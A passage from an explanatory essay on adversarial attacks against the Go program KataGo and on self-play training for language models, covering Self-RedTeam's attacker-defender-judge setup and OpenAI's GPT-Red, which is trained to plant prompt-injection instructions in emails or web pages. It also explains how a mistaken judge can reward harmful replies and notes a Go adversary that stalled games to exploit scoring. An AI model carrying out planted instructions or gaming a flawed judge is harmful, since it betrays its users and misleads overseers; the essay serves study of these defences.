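| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In every round the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, though it seldom reached 100%. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, avoiding the forgetting seen in self-play agents in StarCraft II. Tseng and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the pool of recent games the victim trained on, which still contained the games from every previous round.

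The adversaries improved less steadily. In rounds five to eight, their training was slow, and the researchers stopped it before the victim was searching deeply. They doubt that the victims from those rounds were any harder to exploit than the final one, because the round-nine adversary beats all of them. They think the weaker adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked at all. The victim therefore had only weak opponents to train against in several rounds of defence.

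After nine rounds of training against adversaries, the final victim still lost to the final adversary in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary and all its predecessors took 26% as much computation as training the victim. The victim's total includes the computation used to train the adversaries it had practised against.

Tseng and colleagues then trained two adversaries without access to the victims from the earlier rounds. One, the atari adversary, took 5% as much computation as the victim and beat it reliably only at low search. The other, the "stalling" adversary, won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The web page *Iterated adversarial training* describes how it begins by passing several times. A victim playing White could pass in reply and win at once, because komi would decide an empty board, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. Changing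 the setting defeats the stalling adversary, but the researchers expect that an adversary trained under the new setting would have found another attack.

The defence also made the network weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final victim lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. The games against adversaries may not be the only cause, because the researchers had also switched off some features of KataGo's self-play, such as handicap games, side branches and komi adjustments.

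### The case that the gaps shrink

Defending against a fixed attack takes little computation. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, about 1.3% of the computation used to train the original network. Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, but that the computation needed to find them is the obstacle. They suggest looking for methods that find attacks with less computation, so that a defender could train against many more.

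Newer attacks also seem to need more compute. A rough way to compare them is to divide each adversary's total training by its win rate at 4,096 visits. The original adversary took 23 GPU-days per percentage point. The three later adversaries against KataGo's official networks took 72, 69 and 49, and the final adversary of the nine rounds took 124. The comparison is rough because the last points of a win rate usually take more training than the first, and the later totals include training against older victims.

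KataGo also benefits more from search than it used to. Searching about 2,400 times as much cut the original adversary's win rate by a quarter, while searching only 16 times as much cut the big adversary's by a quarter and the continuous adversary's by more than half. The continuous adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the seeded games left fewer ways to attack, which pushed the adversary towards a narrower one.

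In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu similarly says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions with rings that it used to get wrong.

Neither defence used much computation. If 0.3% of KataGo's games were seeded, practice on rings accounted for only about 55 of the 18,400 GPU-days that the run used between December 2022 and May 2024. The nine-round defence included more games against adversaries, but its victims trained for only 282 GPU-days. A developer who used as much computation to close gaps as KataGo has used to gain strength might do much better, but nobody has tried it.

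### The case that the gaps persist

An attacker who already has an older adversary needs far less compute per point. Starting from the May 2023 adversary, the big adversary took only 293 more GPU-days, or about 4 per point, and it beat a network that had trained more on rings than the continuous adversary's victim. The continuous adversary had taken 1,098 GPU-days from the same starting point. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to the continuous adversary's slow schedule of opponents and its bad luck in settling on a narrow attack that was difficult to improve, rather than to its victim being harder to exploit.

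Attacks at low search also took little compute. The atari adversary passed a 60% win rate against the nine-round victim at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days. The original adversary took longer to do this against the undefended network.

The 18-to-1 cost ratio therefore doesn't clearly favour the defender. A developer can train against an attack only after someone has found it, so closing a gap in advance requires developing both the attack and the defence, while an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers.

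The main evidence is that each defence generalised poorly. The adversaries from all nine rounds captured rings, but the stones inside differed. The first used a small, safe group, the second a very large one, and the last a diamond of four stones. These changes barely matter for a human, because the usual defence is to capture the inner group before losing the ring. For the network, however, the changes were large enough that learning to stop one attack did not stop the next.

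Tseng and colleagues define a standard called human robustness. A program fails it if an observer who knows where the program will go wrong could have a person of ordinary skill take over at those moments, and that person would reliably do much better without the benefit of hindsight. None of the defended programs meet this standard, because an amateur could stop the ring attacks by capturing the inner group, and the gift attack by not making the gift.

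Wu thinks ring-shaped groups break rules of thumb that work almost everywhere else. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't help the group live, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a group that forms a loop can live with two eyes that look false by this rule, because the stones around each eye connect around the loop. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon. Wu says people find it confusing at first but usually understand it after an explanation and a few examples. Networks need many more examples because they seem to learn by covering the variations.

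There are too many variations to cover. In the Go Magic interview, Wu lists some of the things that can change the result of a race to capture:

- how many liberties each group has, and whether the groups share them;
- whether a player must make a preparatory move before filling a liberty;
- the size of each group's eyes;
- whether there is a ko, in which the players can recapture single stones in turn;
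- whether a third or fourth group is involved.

If ten features of a ring position could each take three values, there would be $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. KataGo's volunteers recently generated about 408,000 training games in a week. If 0.3% of those games started with rings, covering every combination once would take about 48 weeks, even with no repeats. Wu therefore expects the network to get most positions right but still fail on particular combinations, and he calls the underlying problem unsolved.

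The number of variations can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary races have the same features and KataGo handles them far better. It has played them in millions of games, and what it learns from one seems to carry over to others. Rings might become manageable too if they were common enough in training, or if the network generalised better from the examples it has.

As alternatives to more seeded games, Tseng and colleagues suggest policy-space response oracles or DeepNash's method, which might discover such attacks and train them away without help. They also suggest letting a program update itself while an opponent is trying to exploit it. A person who has lost one game to a ring will look out for rings in the next, but KataGo's network does not change between games, so an attacker can repeat a successful attack.

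### New networks and new games in 2026

KataGo 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, according to the project's public training log. The main training run began switching its self-play to them in late August. On 15 September the developers wrote that training looked healthy but that the new networks were probably not yet as strong as they should be, because of training problems they were trying to fix.

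The new networks' ratings don't measure how well they handle rings. The ratings come only from games among KataGo's own networks, and the developers warn that this may inflate them slightly. They use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but a weakness that all the networks share and none of them attacks would not show up in the ratings. Nobody seems to have published an adversary trained against any KataGo network newer than May 2024, so it is unknown whether two more years of training and the change of architecture have made the attack harder. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to rings, but it had far less training than these networks and no seeded games.

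In August 2026 Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese news site Phoenix, Ke explained that researchers had used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do the same with messy moves that the program follows passively until it loses. Ke said this works even after giving the program nine stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

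Ke's post very probably describes the ring attack. The weak program was Wang and colleagues' adversary, and Pelrine, who copied it by hand, also won after giving KataGo nine stones. The post describes no new game and doesn't say which program or version Ke meant, so it is not evidence that the attack still works on current networks. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since every similar program researchers have tested misjudges rings, but nobody outside DeepMind can test it.

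A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo two games to one in an official match in Seoul. The Korea Times (2026) reports that he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18.5 points, and won the deciding game by 11.5 points. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap.

Shin's wins do not appear to have involved a blind spot. Nate Morse, a Go teacher, told Lantz in *go lives* that Shin won through strong ordinary play and good preparation. In the second game, Shin played a long, memorised corner sequence that KataGo had predicted would be difficult for him. He also won a fight in the later middle game. Morse added that the organisers had turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games, which probably helped Shin keep his lead.

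KataGo's match against Shin differs most clearly from the ring attack in how KataGo evaluated its position. It rated itself as behind from the start, and in the third game AI analysis never put Shin's chance of winning below 95%. The match therefore shows how much stronger KataGo is than the best human in normal play, but little about how exploitable it is.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

Win rates alone can't show whether the gaps are closing, because they depend on how much effort went into the attack. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring training-compute robustness, the least computation needed to train an adversary to beat a given victim in a chosen share of games, such as half. The adversary may use no more computation per move than the victim.

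Let $T$ be the computation used to train the victim, and $A(T)$ the smallest amount that trains an adversary to win half its games. An attacker could always repeat the victim's own training and win half the games against it, so $A(T)$ is at most $T$. The ratio $A(T)/T$ would show whether more training closes the gaps:

- If the ratio rises towards 1 as $T$ grows, attackers eventually need to build a program about as good as the victim, and cheap blind spots disappear.
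- If it stays level, attacks become more expensive in absolute terms but always cost the same fraction of the victim's training.
- If it falls, the developer's extra training makes the program relatively easier to exploit.

The existing figures aren't enough to decide between these. KataGo's training computation nearly doubled between June 2022 and May 2024, while the successful ring adversaries used 10%, 13%, 13% and 9% as much computation as their victims. That share looks level, but the adversaries had different win rates. A partly trained version of the original adversary, which won almost as often as the finished one, had used only about 1,200 GPU-days, or less than 6% of the victim's training on Tseng and colleagues' estimate. Starting from that figure, the share rose. But each later adversary's total includes the computation used to train an older one, and nobody knows whether training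 a new adversary from scratch would have taken less.

Each of these figures is only an upper bound, because a better attack method might need less computation. Some of the computation went on problems with the training itself. At one stage, for example, the gift adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. It did this in 59% of its games until Tseng and colleagues counted such games as losses, and it stopped only when they made the penalty worse than an ordinary loss.

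A better experiment would use the same attack method on networks from several stages of KataGo's training, start every adversary from random parameters, and repeat each attack a few times to average out luck. It would also include victims that had devoted different shares of their training to defence, since all the defences so far were small. Even four victims with three adversaries each would take about 14,400 GPU-days if each adversary needed 1,200, as the original did. That is two thirds of what it took to train the 2022 network.

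Testing at 256 visits would take less compute. If each of the twelve attacks took 500 GPU-days, as the atari adversary did, the total would be about 6,000 GPU-days. However, that adversary rarely won once the victim used 4,096 visits, so a low-search experiment could find many attacks that fail against KataGo at the search levels people use.

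## Language models trained by self-play

Unlike KataGo, which learns almost everything from games against itself, language models (the networks behind chatbots) first learn to predict enormous amounts of human text, one word or word fragment at a time. Developers then fine-tune them in several ways, and since 2024 researchers have called some of this fine-tuning self-play.

The earlier terms still apply if we treat the prompt as the board position and the model's reply as the move. *SPADE* (2026) lists sparse rewards and the shift from a game's closed world to open-ended language as some of the difficulties of applying self-play to language models. It can also be hard to tell who won. The rules determine the winner in Go, but methods for language models differ widely in how they decide it.

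| Kind of training | Who plays | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Telling its own text from a reference | A new model against its previous version | A fixed collection of reference answers |
| Text games | One model in both seats | The rules of the game |
| Proposer and solver | One model sets problems and solves them | Usually a program that checks the answer |
| Attacker and defender | One side tries to provoke a bad reply, the other tries to avoid giving one | Often another language model |

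### Telling its own text from a reference

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The current model answers 50,000 prompts that already have reference answers. A copy then trains to make the reference answers more likely and the model's own answers less likely. The copy becomes the current model for the next round.

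Let $y$ be the reference answer to prompt $x$, $y'$ the model's own answer, $p_t$ the current model's probabilities and $p$ the new model's. Training minimises the average of

$$\log\left(1+e^{-d}\right), \qquad d = \lambda\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right].$$

Chen and colleagues prove that, if each round of training finds the exact minimum, the new probabilities are proportional to $p_t\,(p_{\text{ref}}/p_t)^{1/\lambda}$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ describes the reference text. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally common in the reference text, and the model gives one of them 80%. With $\lambda = 2$, that share falls to 67%, 59% and 54% over three rounds. It doesn't cycle, because the target is fixed. With $\lambda$ below 0.5, each round would overshoot the target by more than the error it corrects, so the probabilities would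 swing further and further from it. They note that a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable as the model nears the reference.

The method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmark tests from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and the last two together added about one point. Further ordinary training on the same reference answers added less than one point.

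The gains fade because SPIN can at best match the reference text, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The dialogues in that text came from OpenAI's models, though Chen and colleagues call the text human, so SPIN mostly taught a small model to imitate stronger ones more closely. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) adds the starting model's answers as a third point of comparison, to keep training stable as the newest answers approach the reference. Neither method has an opponent that benefits from the model's mistakes, so exploitability has no direct meaning here.

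### Text games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to AlphaZero. One model plays both sides in three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation over resources. At each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move, and it receives a reward of +1, 0 or −1 when the game ends.

One seat usually has an advantage, so the program keeps a running average result for each seat in each game and subtracts it from the reward. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages +0.4, a win from that seat counts as +0.6 and a win from the other seat as +1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

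The aim was better reasoning in general, and the results for a four-billion-parameter model are good.

| | Before training | After imitating 25,000 expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on eight reasoning benchmarks | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Win rate in the three training games | 18.2% | 39.1% | 47.1% |
| Win rate in harder versions of those games | 11.0% | 18.4% | 36.1% |

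The win rates in the training games are against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that was not used in this training. Over those games and three unfamiliar ones, the self-play model averaged 59.5%. An instruction-tuned model without this self-play averaged 57.6%, so most of the gain in playing strength is relative to an untuned model.

Testing agents against a single outside opponent can hide large differences in skill between them. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained three specialists, each on one game, and tested them on Pig Dice, which none had practised. All three beat Gemini in at least 97% of games, but when they played each other, the poker specialist won 92% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1%.

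Liu, Yu and colleagues also report that the model won between 51% and 52% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, and they take this as a sign of a steadily adapting challenge. A model that had stopped improving, or that was cycling slowly through the same strategies, could have the same win rate. They report no trained best response to the model, although a single round of Kuhn poker has only twelve situations in which a player must decide. Someone could estimate the model's exploitability in an afternoon by sampling its choice a few hundred times in each.

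*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports a harder test, in a repeated game between a hider and a seeker. A model trained against a frozen copy of itself gained about 27 points over 50 rounds against a simple opponent that repeats winning choices and changes losing ones. It roughly broke even against an opponent built to reason about the other player's thinking, and lost about 11 points to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Losing to a more capable model doesn't reveal a blind spot. Each figure is also based on only 20 matches per seat.

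A later run is more suggestive. It replaced the frozen opponent with a newer version between rounds of training. When the model played both sides, the seeker's winnings grew from 6.8 points to 17. If the game is fair under perfect play, as the similar game of matching pennies is, a hider who chose at random would have done better than the trained one.

A model can also get good results while making many bad moves, as happened in Nim. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained a small model on single moves of a board game, without self-play, and compared its play with a perfect solver's. The small model drew all 16 games against one commercial model, though only 77% of its moves in completed games were optimal. It lost 84 games to stronger models.

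### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the game with programming tasks that one model both proposes and solves. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it sees two of the three (program, input and output) and must supply the third. When the program is missing, the solver gets example inputs and outputs and a short description. The computer checks the answer by running code.

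The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. If it succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts at a problem, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1. \end{cases}$$

If the solver attempts a problem eight times, the proposer earns 0.875 when the solver succeeds once and nothing when it succeeds every time. The proposer also earns nothing when the solver never succeeds, since the problem may be impossible and teaches little. This rule makes blind spots harder to find, because the proposer gets no reward for a kind of problem that the solver always fails, whereas an adversary in Go gets its full reward for a position that the victim always loses. The problems that the solver fails stay in the store of past tasks, so it may still practise on them.

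The method raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. But the contest between the roles explains little of this gain. In a test on a related model, the full method gained 7.0 points, while a version that never trained the proposer gained 5.6. Zhao and colleagues report benchmark scores but no test against an adversary.

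According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most self-play for language models has stayed in areas like these, where a program can check the answer. Safety training is an exception.

### An attacker, a defender and a judge

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to trick the defender. The defender replies, and a separate judge model classifies the request and the reply. The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything. If each part of the reward counts one point, the defender gets the scores below, and the attacker gets the opposite.

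| Request | Defender's reply | For avoiding harm | For refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helps | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. They assume that a refusal scores 0. The defender can always refuse, so it must average at least 0 at equilibrium. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could send it every time and push the average below 0, which is impossible at equilibrium.

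The proof assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues say is difficult in practice. It also assumes an attacker that can send any prompt, while the trained attacker rewrites requests from a list. In the proof, "safe" means rated safe by the judge. If the judge fails to recognise some kind of harmful request and the harm in the reply, it scores the exchange as harmless, giving the defender 0 for refusing and +2 for helping. Training then pushes the defender towards the harmful reply. The attacker loses points each time it sends such a request, and loses more because another part of its reward requires the judge to class the rewritten request the same way as the original. The theorem still holds because the judge rates every reply as safe.

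Go has no equivalent of this error because the rules score the finished game correctly. Even if the value network misjudges a ring, an adversary that captures the ring gets its reward.

Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam cut the success of attacks on already fine-tuned models by up to 95%. Most of the evidence comes from 14 safety benchmarks. The attacks in them are new to the defender, but a benchmark, like a rating pool, contains only the opponents that someone thought to include.

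### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind, in which OpenAI trained an attacker mainly for prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. In each training game, the attacker may edit one such item and try versions on the defender before submitting one. The attacker scores if the defender carries out the planted instructions, and the defender scores if it resists and finishes its original task. Both sides then update.

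GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 and ran several tests on the new model.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| The strongest GPT-Red attacks, task collections and a whole area of work (coding agents), all left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
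| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks written by people for that competition | None succeeded, after a correction for one grading error |

These are large improvements on earlier models, and the tests include attacks and tasks outside the training set. However, all the tests are OpenAI's own, and the human attacks predate GPT-5.6.

The figure under 4% is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In May 2023, KataGo had likewise learned to beat the original adversary, but it lost nearly half its games once that adversary trained further against it. GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 before submitting them, which makes the test harder than a replay of old attacks. But Wallace and colleagues report no attacker newly trained against the finished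 GPT-5.6, so it is unknown how exploitable that model is in this game.

### Which explanations carry over

Proposer-and-solver training can produce cycles somewhat like those in StarCraft II. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that developers usually require variety only within the current batch of problems, so the proposer can return to kinds of problem it used a few rounds earlier. They also tend to measure variety by wording, so a reworded problem that needs the same skill counts as new. The paper adds that after early gains, this training often stops improving and may collapse.

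Attackers and defenders also keep adapting to each other, but the evidence for forgetting is weaker. In a smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success dipped each time the defender learned to resist a method, and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker had made real progress, at least on that one kind of task. To guard against forgetting, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) stores a model's past failures and trains on them again, much as AlphaStar's league kept frozen copies of old opponents.

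The best-supported explanation is overfitting to a training partner. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that did not learn, it did well against that defender and worse against others. Self-play with a single defender often ended with the attacker using one narrow class of attack, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the rest, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues saw the same narrowing in an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse than that attacker's, by a measure of similarity in meaning.

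In theory, language models differ most from Go programs in the range of situations their training covers. AlphaZero trains only on positions its own play reaches, while a language model trains on text about a vast range of situations before self-play starts. This should help, but the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games still lost most of its test games to the ring attack, probably because people rarely play rings either.

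Pretraining also teaches a model language in general, but not necessarily how to behave under attack, which it learns from far fewer examples. Because an attacker can give the model almost any text, the mismatch between training and attack in the earlier bound on exploitability could be enormous, though nobody has measured it for a language model. GPT-5.6's results are consistent with such a mismatch, since some of the attacks and tasks left out of its training still defeated it far more often than GPT-Red's new attempts did. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, long conversations and attempts to obtain forbidden content.

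Most language models have no close counterpart to tree search. In *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel says that AlphaGo's search suggests a better move at every turn, while simple reinforcement learning for language models has to work out which of perhaps 100,000 tokens led to a right answer.

A language model can still repeat its own errors when it checks its own answers. *R-Diverse* notes that some proposer-and-solver methods replace the checking program with signals from the model, such as whether its answers agree. If a model gets a problem right in 30% of attempts and makes the same mistake in the other 70%, a majority vote among five attempts is right only 16% of the time, and a vote among twenty-five about 2%. Training on the vote would reinforce the mistake, as KataGo's search does when it never explores the move that refutes it.

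Wallace and colleagues tested their models at roughly one high level of reasoning, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning protects a model from attack the way deeper search partly protects KataGo. They did find that extra computation helps the attacker. An attacker that could try an attack, read the response and revise succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

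### Is Go a guide to language models?

The case for using Go as a guide is that the game favours the defender. It has exact rules and certain results, training games are easy to generate, and a player has at most a few hundred moves to consider each turn. Even so, KataGo still lost to new adversaries after nine rounds of attack and defence. Attackers can write anything to a language model, and the model often learns from a judge that makes mistakes, so there is little reason to expect it to be easier to defend.

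The Go experiments also exposed a measurement problem that is not specific to Go. A defence can look nearly complete against the attackers it trained on and fail against a new one. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that a language model trained on a limited set of attacks learns the patterns in that set, while adaptive attackers still get through. They cite a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues, which found that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences.

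Language models that never trained by self-play also fall for attacks, so self-play can't be the main source of their weakness. In OpenAI's experiment, it was part of the remedy. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust, and did so faster, than defenders trained against fixed attackers. This is because GPT-Red, the attacker, is trained only to find the defender's errors, whereas KataGo trains against a copy that shares its own. GPT-Red is more like the exploiters in AlphaStar's league than an opponent in ordinary self-play.

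Many uses of language models also have no opponent. A model that solves mathematics problems for students needs a low average error on the problems they ask, and a rare failure does limited damage when nobody tries to provoke it. Where there is an attacker, developers can add protections outside the model, though Wallace and colleagues left these out of their competition test. A frozen Go program plays a match without such protections.

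The Go results therefore seem a better guide to how to test language models than to why they fail. A direct comparison would start from one pretrained model and train two defenders with the same computing power, one by self-play and the other on a fixed set of attacks. Researchers would then freeze both, train a new attacker against each on the same budget, and record how its success grows with training. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a large model. A version that needs less computing would continue GPT-Red's training against a frozen GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers against its newer models, so it may soon have that result, though it may not publish it.
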